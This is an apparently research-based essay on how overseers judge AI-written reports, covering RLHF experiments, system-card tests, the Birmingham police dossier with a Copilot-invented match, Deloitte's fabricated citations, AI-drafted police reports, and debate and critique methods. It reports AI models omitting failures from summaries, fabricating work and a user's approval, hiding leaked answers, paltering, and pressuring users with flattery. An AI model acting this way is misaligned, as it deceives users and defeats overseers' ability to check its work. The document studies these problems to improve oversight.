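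They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. With the new model and prompts but the old cut-off stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story. Even with the cut-off stories, though, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not explain everything that went wrong in the original.

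Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the answers that remained wrong had become more convincing. Even if they had, an overseer might still be better off. With the approval rates from the earlier illustration, if accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and approval of wrong answers rose from 40% to 64%, the share of approved answers that are right would still rise from 66% to 76%.

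The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics say in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

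Wen's team replied in the same post that they had deliberately designed the flaws in the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also said that cutting off long inputs was common in training software, and that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people. One commenter objected that the original paper presents its training as natural, and that later papers had cited it on that understanding. The critics also note that the paper never mentions the missing stories.

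As its critics say, the study does not show what RLHF does in general. But the condition it created resembles the position of many overseers, who judge a report without seeing the material behind it. If a developer collected ratings from councillors who had read the bus reports but not the accounts, the reward model could learn only what convinces a councillor. Together the two studies suggest that training on approval is most dangerous when the people or models giving it cannot check the answer.

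### What graders reward in newer models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased both satisfaction and misleading language. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a test called Marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). A person could check every sentence of an answer that palters, find none false and still form a false belief.

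Newer models also learn from AI graders, which have their own biases. Anthropic tested the effect of this in the system card (a report on abilities and safety tests) for its model Claude Mythos 5. While the model worked on coding tasks from its training, researchers weakened the internal activity that corresponds to being graded. The model then became less likely to call minor decisions "judgment calls", draw attention to its own good conduct or declare that it had followed the instructions. Its grades for behaviour also fell, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits.

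Anthropic considered the effects mostly superficial because the code hardly changed. It also ran these tests on a slightly different version of the model. But a reader may take all three habits as signs of a careful and honest author, and those signs would be unreliable if a model had learned the habits because graders liked them.

### Summaries that leave out failures

AI agents now work for hours on a task and then summarise what they did. An overseer who reads only the summary depends on the model for both the work and the account of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes three ways such accounts mislead in real coding sessions. The model may report something as working when it could not verify it, leave out errors that appeared, or say that unfinished work is done. A summary counts as misleading if it would give someone who read nothing else a false picture when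 the model had the correct information, regardless of intent.

The model may also invent the work it reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, in which researchers broke or restricted the tools that agents needed. When a download failed, an agent might make up the file's contents, save them under the expected name and report success, so an overseer who checked only that the file existed would not discover the failure.

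Anthropic has measured how often its models leave failures out of their work summaries. In the test for Claude Opus 4.8, each model received the record of a coding task that had gone partly wrong, for example because some tests had failed or a requested feature was missing. It had to summarise the work as if it were its own. Nobody asked whether anything had gone wrong, and some requests began by praising the work. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

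Suppose an agent fails at some part of 10% of its tasks and never reports a failure that did not happen. If it hides 27.6% of its failures, about one in 34 summaries that report complete success is false. If it hides 3.7%, the figure is one in 244. This is a large improvement, although overseers also find it harder to keep checking when false summaries are rarer.

Rates of dishonest summaries depend heavily on how the test is built. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on records chosen because the model that did the original work had given a misleading summary. Earlier Claude models summarized these records dishonestly more than half the time. Mythos 5 did far better than most of them, though slightly worse than Opus 4.8. Anthropic notes that the records were shorter than those where it sees this problem in practice, so the rates may not carry over to long tasks.

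Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports much lower figures for training. On tasks shared by several models, the final report contradicted the model's actions in 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% of attempts by Mythos 5.1. These figures cover all attempts, including those with no failure to hide. They also come from an automated check that flags only clear contradictions, while the summary tests counted omissions. The rate among tasks that went wrong could therefore be much higher.

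A summary can also mention a problem in a way that makes it look harmless. In another test for Mythos 5, a program calculated statistics for 42 people and treated two missing ages as zero, so the average age came out as 35.2 instead of 37.0. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Mythos 5 left the zeros in. Its summary mentioned that they lowered the results but called them the program's "convention", so someone skimming it could easily think they were deliberate.

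Anthropic found models working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but rare cases can still matter if they defeat a safeguard. In one session at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it made up a quote from the user giving permission.

### Reasons that do not describe the reasoning

A model's explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer even if every fact in it is true. The answer comes from a long series of calculations, and the explanation is more text that the model generates. Training on approval rewards explanations that satisfy readers, who cannot see the calculations and so cannot check the explanations against them. For example, the model that chose the same letter for 98% of reading questions wrote a different argument about the story each time, but the story can have had little to do with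 its choice.

Anthropic measured one form of this in Claude Mythos 5. The model solved problems using the company's own computer systems, where the researchers had made it easy for the answers to leak. When Mythos 5 had seen a leaked answer and its instructions explicitly told it to report any leaks, it still failed to do so about 25% of the time. Someone who read only its solution in those cases would have thought the model had worked out the answer without help.

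This figure does not measure how often the explanations were false, because a model might see a leaked answer and still solve the problem independently. The researchers rarely found the model considering how to hide what it had seen. But when the instructions called using leaked information "cheating", all the Claude models became less likely to mention that information in their final explanations. A strict rule against a shortcut may therefore make a model's report less open about whether it took the shortcut.

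Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but checking a report against that reasoning may not reveal a problem. According to *Why do models task game*, models that misrepresent their work often show no plan to deceive anyone. Before a misleading summary, the reasoning typically contains only a remark such as "Let me summarize what I've done." In the same analysis, models that cheated more on tasks also tended to make up plausible answers to impossible questions more often, which may point to a general habit of producing whatever looks right.

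A model can behave better without its written reasoning becoming more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The drop in flags could therefore reflect both better conduct and less visible misconduct, depending on how much the monitor relied on that reasoning.

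Asking the model directly works better than waiting for it to volunteer the information. In Anthropic's test, the Claude models acknowledged the leaked answers in the vast majority of cases when asked about them in a follow-up message. But the overseer has to think to ask, and a coherent report gives them little reason to. Logs of the files a model opened and the commands it ran are a better check, because they record what happened independently of the model's account. If the model claims in the bankruptcy report that it examined the bus operator's accounts, the council can check the log to see whether it opened them.

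## A police dossier with an invented match, and a test of police supervisors

In October 2025, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group a report citing a football match that never took place. The council had no log to check. Safety advisory groups bring together a local authority, the police and others to advise on safety at events. The Birmingham group was considering a match on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and it advised that no Maccabi fans should attend. Two inquiries later compared what the police had told the group with other records. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, gave the preliminary findings of the police inspectorate, which he then headed. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, gave its findings in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

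### How the police came to recommend a ban

The police first planned for Maccabi fans to attend. In early September they received reliable intelligence of tension in Birmingham, including a call among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. Both inquiries accepted that the match was high-risk. According to the committee, the police came to favour a ban because of how they viewed the violence in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax.

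On 1 October 2025 a West Midlands officer discussed that violence with Dutch commanders on a video call that nobody recorded. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and threw the notes away. Accounts of the call differ, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch said. The police also read official Dutch reports and gathered some information about other Maccabi matches, but they apparently spoke to no other foreign police force. A speech in the House of Commons, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), named Greece, Ukraine and Denmark as countries where Maccabi had played more recently and with less trouble.

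The police briefed the safety group in person on 7 October. Cooke found this briefing broadly accurate, apart from one officer's remark about how many Palestinian flags fans had burned. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding the fans, because the proposal had met some challenge. The police commander in overall charge replied on 10 October with a letter containing several false or unbalanced statements about Amsterdam. The police did not repeat these statements at a second oral briefing on 16 October. The group decided that day that Maccabi should get no tickets.

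The decision drew heavy criticism, including from the prime minister. The group agreed to reconsider it on 24 October, and the chair asked for written evidence that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The police submitted their report the day before that meeting. It contained much more detail than the oral briefings, but also more errors, and the fans remained banned.

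### Eight errors in the written report

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report, and said there were others.

| What the police report claimed | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had run several sources together and wrongly stated the result as fact |
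| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not the areas where Muslims live |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and fans damaged other taxis |
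| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Seven of the eight errors are about Amsterdam, and all seven make either the disorder or the Maccabi fans look worse. Cooke called the claim about the Israeli military a conflation rather than an exaggeration, but it would still have made the fans seem more dangerous. The claim about the river presented the victim's side as the attackers. The eighth error, the invented match, does not describe how the fans behave.

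Careless copying should produce some errors that make the fans look better, such as reporting 500 Dutch officers instead of 1,200, as well as some that make them look worse. If seven independent errors were each equally likely to go either way, all seven would make the fans look worse only once in 128 times (0.5^7). The real odds are less striking, because some of the errors may share a source and an inspector is more likely to list errors that mattered to the decision. But the pattern fits Cooke's conclusion that confirmation bias influenced both what the police told the group and how strongly they said it.

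Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced the recommendation. He also stressed that the disorder in Amsterdam had been significant. According to the committee, Dutch accounts agree that some Maccabi fans caused trouble first and that some local people then responded with antisemitic violence. A report that said this would have supported a warning about the match, though the fans would have looked less like the only danger.

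### Checks that could have caught the errors

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for checking such material, but some of the report's contents bypassed it. The officer responsible for intelligence on the match did not help prepare the report. The police also had evidence against their own claims. Cooke notes that they had already assessed official Dutch reports, which recorded the Maccabi supporter in the canal and the single injured officer.

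The police also passed up a chance to hear another view by not consulting local Jewish representatives until after they had recommended the ban. They did consult the Community Security Trust, a Jewish organisation, but its representative warned them that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jews. Yet they told the safety group on 7 October that Jewish community groups were among those who had raised concerns about the match. The group would have seen this as agreement from another independent source.

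The group had only about a day to read the report and had reason to assume that the police had checked their facts. Still, the Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The city's mayor had reported on them within days, and the Dutch justice inspectorate published a longer report in May 2025. Anyone could have checked a list of past fixtures for the West Ham match.

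The police also gave two different figures for the number of officers the Dutch had deployed, 2,000 in their letter of 10 October and 5,000 in their report two weeks later. A member who compared the two documents would have had good reason to ask where the figures came from. Dutch commanders told the inspectorate that they had mentioned 5,000 officers on the video call, but for a match in Paris. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later told MPs that the figure was a "professional assumption".

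Overseers do not always doubt a report when they have evidence against it. On 1 December, Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, quoted the Dutch inspectorate's report at length to MPs. That report contradicted the police account. In the same session he said he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, though his enquiries were continuing.

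The members of the safety group may have accepted the police's story out of deference rather than because it convinced them. Cooke noted that more officers than usual, and more senior ones, attended the meetings. He thought the police made their case so strongly that the group had little choice but to accept it. Some councillors in the group had also campaigned against the match, and the committee could not rule out political influence.

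The group had already made its decision once before the written report arrived. The committee said that after accepting the recommendation, the group needed to go back to the police for more reasons because the evidence behind it was so thin. A report written to justify a decision will almost certainly support it, so the group could learn something only by checking the specific facts in the report.

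### Where the invented match came from

Guildford twice gave MPs the wrong source for the West Ham match before giving the right one. On 1 December he said it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January 2026 he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. But another member of the force told the inspectorate that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning an invention presented as fact. Guildford confirmed this in a letter on 12 January and apologised. The committee accepted that he had not known this earlier, although others in the force knew by 6 January. He has since retired.

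The person who used Copilot appears to have done so without authorisation, and did not at first tell the chief constable. The chief constable, who had to answer for the report, therefore could not say where one of its sentences came from, even after MPs had asked him directly whether AI was involved. American standards for intelligence reports would have required the authors to describe their sources, which might have exposed the problem before anyone relied on the report.

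Cooke's letter traced only the West Ham match to AI. In February the committee reported confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. It said some AI-derived information was already in the letter of 10 October, but did not say exactly which claims came from AI.

This affects what role AI could have played in the decision. The West Ham match cannot explain the ban, because it appeared in a report written a week later. The claims in the letter of 10 October could have contributed, because the group received the letter before deciding. The police left them out of the briefing on 16 October, but Cooke assumes that the commanders had them in mind when they recommended the ban. But the police also had the intelligence about local tension and the prospect of protests, so they might have recommended a ban without the false claims.

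The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is still looking into the case. In August 2026 it announced that it was investigating Guildford, one senior officer and one staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. None of this has been established, and the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC also says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but the ban was already in place by then, so the briefing can only have helped to maintain it.

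The inspectorate's final report repeated the finding about Copilot. It also recommended that safety groups declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). West Midlands Police has said it no longer allows AI in this kind of intelligence work. With a declaration, the group would at least have known which sentences to check, though in experiments labels alone have done little to make people more careful.

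The Birmingham case is limited evidence about AI-written reports. People chose the evidence, wrote the report and approved it, and there is no sign that a model composed the argument for a ban. The case does show that several experienced readers can miss a false detail when it fits an account they already find believable. Haste and deference may explain this as well as coherence does. The detail was also dull, and nobody had a reason to dispute it.

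Copilot's account of the match included an opponent, a competition and a date. A person who misremembers a match will usually be vague about it, so such precision normally suggests that someone has looked the fact up. It is much weaker evidence of checking when a model can produce the same kind of detail for a match that nobody played.

### A consultant's report with invented references

In another case from 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 237-page report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on an automated system for penalising people on welfare, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The department accepted the report and published it in July.

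Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in the report, including a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and alerted the media. The Associated Press reported in October that the first error he noticed was a book attributed to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its title lay outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

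The invented sources made the recommendations look better researched than they were. The recommendations may still be sound, but if they could stand without those sources, they were not based on them. Anyone at the department could have looked up the references, but readers seldom check citations, and people who know the supposed author's work are the most likely to notice that a cited book does not exist.

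In both cases, people with the authority to reject a report accepted it, and outsiders exposed its errors using knowledge from outside the report. Rudge knew the professor's field. In Birmingham, *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about the claims attributed to them. But such cases become known only if someone notices the errors, so they cannot show how often reviewers miss them. To measure that, researchers need to give reviewers a set of reports and record which ones they approve.

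### Supervisors who could not tell which reports used AI

Some American police officers now use software that drafts their reports. The podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (Just Science, 2026) explains how it works. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a report, following instructions that the vendor keeps secret. The officer edits and signs the draft, and a supervisor decides whether to approve it.

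The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues tested whether supervisors judge police reports differently when officers write them with AI. They recruited 92 officers ranked sergeant or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 22 years. The supervisors made 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without knowing which had involved AI. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, officers had written 20 of the 80 with Axon's AI tool Draft One.

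The supervisors could not tell which reports were written with AI, and their discrimination score of 0.50 was the same as guessing. They rated the two kinds of report about equally for overall quality, but rated those written with AI lower for accuracy. The difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile for accuracy to about the 36th. Even so, they approved about 22% of each kind.

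These results complicate the idea that AI text makes reviewers overconfident. The supervisors did not think more highly of the AI-assisted reports, and they approved few reports of either kind. The AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read, so fluency cannot have helped them. The supervisors also seem to have noticed a weakness that coherent writing might have hidden.

But noticing it did not lead them to reject more of the reports. They also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, probably rightly, because a model that works only from a transcript has no access to what the officer saw. In the podcast, Adams argues that an officer's perceptions are essential to a police report. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, gives the example of a witness who sweats and looks around nervously while telling a plausible story. A supervisor who approves a report without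 such details may pass on a tidy account of what people said that doesn't show whether the officer believed them.

The ACLU, which campaigns against these tools, gives experienced police managers too much credit when it suggests that they are not fooled by them. A low rating protects nobody if supervisors approve the report anyway. Suppose that 30% of conventional reports and 40% of AI-assisted ones contain a serious error, and that supervisors approve 22% of each kind whether or not there is an error. Out of 1,000 reports of each kind, they would approve 66 conventional and 88 AI-assisted reports with a serious error.

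But the experiment was too small to show that accuracy ratings have no effect on approval. If supervisors approved only the reports they rated highest for accuracy, and the ratings followed a bell curve, a fall from the 50th to the 36th percentile would cut the approval rate from 22% to about 13%. With about 89 evaluations of AI-assisted reports, the measured difference in approval could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a fall of nine points.

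The lower accuracy rating is uncertain too. Its p-value was 0.038, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if AI made no difference. But the supervisors rated six qualities, and if those ratings were independent, there would be a 26% chance (1 − 0.95^6) that at least one would reach the usual 5% threshold by luck. Adams and colleagues point out that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six. If each rating were equally likely to be higher or lower, all six would go in the same direction about 3% of the time. However, a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities, so the 3% figure overstates the evidence.

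These ratings are also opinions about accuracy. Researchers would have to compare the reports with the body-camera footage to learn how many false statements the supervisors approved.

Axon's own research was more favourable. Axon's *Draft One* summarises a double-blind study with 24 experts, in which reports drafted with the product scored significantly higher than officers' own on terminology and coherence, and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a similar comparison of 113 pairs of reports. Those written with an AI system averaged 4.20 for terminology, and the others averaged 3.97.

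The five qualities that Axon lists do not include accuracy. The tool may make reports both more coherent and less accurate, a combination that should worry overseers. But Axon and Adams used different reports and different reviewers, so their results cannot show that any one report had both properties.

Users' impressions are no substitute for such tests. In a randomised trial, Adams's team found that Draft One saved officers no time, yet about half of them said it had. Adams told Just Science that he himself had expected it to save time.

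### When the draft changes the reviewer's memory

The officer who edits an AI draft is its first reviewer and has an advantage over any supervisor because the officer was at the scene. That advantage depends on the officer's memory, which the draft may alter. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, and the researchers tested how an AI-generated report affected what they remembered a day later. A conference abstract by the same team, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), states that errors in such reports can distort people's memory and view of an incident. Two safeguards, including actively reviewing the report, gave only partial protection.

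These people had only read about the incident, so the memory of an officer who witnessed it may hold up better. But if the effect carries over, an officer could approve a false sentence because the report had changed what the officer remembers. The officer's agreement with the report would then wrongly look like independent confirmation.

Quinn and Adams both think that officers remember an incident better if they write about it themselves. Adams suggests that officers make notes or dictate their own account before the model drafts anything, and then edit every sentence of the draft. Nobody on the podcast cited a test of this procedure with AI-written police reports. However, the notes or dictation would record what the officer remembered before reading the draft, and a supervisor could compare that record with the final report.

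## Reviewers who questioned the model or heard a second one

The police supervisors could not question the software that had drafted the reports they judged, but someone who gets a report from a chatbot can ask it for reasons and point out mistakes. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Kellogg, Lakhani and colleagues studied what happens when people do this, summarising the results in an MIT Sloan Management Review article in February 2026. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a log of 4,339 prompts and 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output. These consultants checked facts, asked the model to justify its claims, pointed out inconsistencies and argued for other answers.

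GPT-4 defended its first recommendation more strongly as the consultants pushed harder. It first added statistics and other supporting material. If a consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, and later a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and partnership. One reply apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing financial data. The abstract of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model supplied large amounts of unrequested data, which could lead people to override their own judgment.

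These accounts describe what the model wrote, but not how often it persuaded a consultant to abandon a right answer. Downes, a writer on education technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer and notes that GPT-4 dates from 2023. The escalation may also look more common than it was, because a consultant whose first challenge worked had no reason to send a second. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports a sample of 244 consultants. If the 72 are the ones who tried to validate the output, about 70% of the sample never tried.

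### What the author's reply can reveal

Suppose a councillor asks the model that wrote the bankruptcy report whether the bank would refuse to renew the loan. The model still has only the fall in passengers, the date of the loan and the director's resignation. It can write that banks dislike lending to shrinking companies, which makes the report more detailed and coherent, but nobody has asked the bank what it would do. The reply adds evidence only if the model finds something new, such as the bank's letter.

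Whether a model keeps its answer when challenged is a little evidence about whether the answer is right. In a test in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a model chose between an answer labelled as the AI's and one labelled as a physician's. It kept the AI's answer about 97% of the time when that answer was right, and about 70% of the time when it was wrong and the physician was right. If a report has a 70% chance of being right and the model that wrote it behaves the same way, that chance rises only to 76% if the model keeps its answer and falls to 19% if it concedes. But this example assumes that the reviewer offers the right answer whenever the report is wrong, which few reviewers can do. A concession would also provide no evidence if the model gave way to everyone who objected.

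Questioning can also expose a wrong answer by getting the model to contradict itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. When asked directly, the model had got three of each person's four questions right and one wrong. On the question it had got wrong, 72 of the 192 people (38%) reached the right answer. In 40 of those 72 conversations, people had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time.

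The overall results imply that people also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. They spent about seven minutes on each question and were right 71% of the time overall, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the model's original answers. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose errors are consistent. In the reading experiment by Wen's team, training on human approval appears to have made wrong arguments more consistent.

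### Debate before a judge

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question that model. Consultancy is the closest match to a one-sided report, except that researchers usually make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time.

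*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy using science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The models had the whole story, but the judges saw only a question, two possible answers and up to 900 words of argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments. In earlier research, people who could read the story scored 89% on questions of this kind.

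The debaters could quote from the story, and a separate tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, so the judges had some evidence that neither debater could have invented. Khan and colleagues point out that without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a version of the story in which it was right. In debates, judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations. In consultancies, they usually erred because they failed to get the important quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Letting judges question the debaters did not make them more accurate.

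Later experiments with human judges found smaller gains. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, judge claims about COVID-19. Both the debaters and the consultants could cite reference sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known facts about science and technology. Their debaters had no source text to quote, so the second model added only more text, though its task was to attack the first model's argument. The table shows the share of judges who were right before and after hearing the arguments. For the stories, the "before" figure comes from separate judgments made without arguments.

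| What people judged | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories they could not read (2024) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Claims about COVID-19 (2025) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Little-known science and technology (2026) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

The last row is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, below what guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and in groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text.

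Rahman's results show what a wrong consultant can do. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, and 51% of these judges changed to the wrong answer. Taking all the sessions together, people ended up agreeing with 63% of the wrong consultants and disagreeing with 16% of the right ones. Their confidence was poor too. The researchers measured it with the Brier score:

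Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one side. They would have scored better in consultancies by saying 50% every time. Each session took about 11 minutes.

However, a good model writes wrong reports much less than half the time. If it is right with probability *a*, and people accept right and wrong positions as often as Rahman's judges did, then

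accuracy after a one-sided report = 0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*)

When the model is right 90% of the time, this gives 79% accuracy. A debate always presents one right answer and one wrong one, so its accuracy would stay at 70% however good the model was. On these figures, debate does better only if the model is right less than about 70% of the time. An overseer could still use debate on reports that seem doubtful, or tell the judge which side the model favours.

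Recchia and colleagues tested something close to that last arrangement. Before questioning the model, half of their 192 participants read its arguments for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the group did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, though its result agrees with the earlier finding that people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides.

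Adding judges may help more than adding discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgments by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Groups that discussed the debate were 63% accurate before the discussion and 62% accurate after it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who writes down a judgment before seeing the report can later compare the two. The judgment adds information from outside the report's story if the reviewer has read the evidence or knows the subject, but a councillor who has never seen the bus operator's accounts can only guess.

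*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table combines the results of these three designs, which did not differ significantly, so the benefit may not be specific to judging first.

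| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced false acceptance by 16 percentage points, but people using them were still much worse at catching the AI's errors than people who had worked without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that accuracy on the three-quarters of questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. People also found the three designs more complex to use. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), later studies also found that such methods make people rely less on wrong advice without making them better at knowing when to rely on advice.

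An AI's reasoning can still sway people who have already made a decision, as it did in the hiring experiment. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) describes people who answered medical questions and then read a model's text. One gave up a correct answer after fixing on a phrase emphasised in the text. Another changed an answer about earwax because of the text's suggestion that the patient, who reported hearing well, might have undiagnosed hearing loss.

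It may matter little whether doctors see an AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which some American physicians saw the AI's diagnosis first, while others gave their own and then read a comparison of the two. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both orders produced better diagnoses than conventional resources, but that physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

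### Critiques by another model

Kellogg's team advises companies to run "judge agents", models that criticise the output of other models. A critique can save a reviewer time if it names a specific error. A councillor who reads "The report says the bank will refuse, but page 3 says it renewed the loan twice" knows where to look, whereas "The section on the loan is unconvincing" only gives them another opinion. Someone still has to check even a specific critique, because the second model can also invent errors.

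*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested how well people judge critiques of answers better than their own. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small AI model got 46% of answers right, and its critiques of those answers were right 48% of the time. People who assessed the answers were right 53% of the time, and people who assessed the critiques were right 56% of the time. In a test of English with a larger model, people took 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15 minutes to assess the AI's critiques.

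That is a promising saving, but these accuracy figures combine two kinds of error, approving a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. People also became more confident at each level. On the mathematics questions, with the larger model, their average confidence rating rose from 2.19 to 3.63. An overseer would need to know whether confidence rose because people judged better or because they had read more argument.

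A shared critique can also make reviewers agree for the wrong reason. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a tiny trial with one paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four other people, all working from the same detailed AI critique, rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. An editor might take these close ratings as four independent opinions, though much of the agreement could come from the shared critique. Because the trial used a single paper and had no correct rating for comparison, it cannot show which group judged better.

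Debate may not make a judge more accurate if the judge is also a model. In Carro's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before reading debates and 79% afterwards, a fall that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. A company that uses a model to check reports would therefore need to test that model on reports whose accuracy the company already knows.

### Checking claims against sources

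Reviewers who compare each claim with its source get information from outside the story, as long as they read the source itself and not the model's account of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking AI answers drawn from a document: the whole document, passages that a search tool had found in it, and an explanation written by a model. The passages and explanations both saved time, but people with explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at noticing wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, though the whole document may be better for complex ones.

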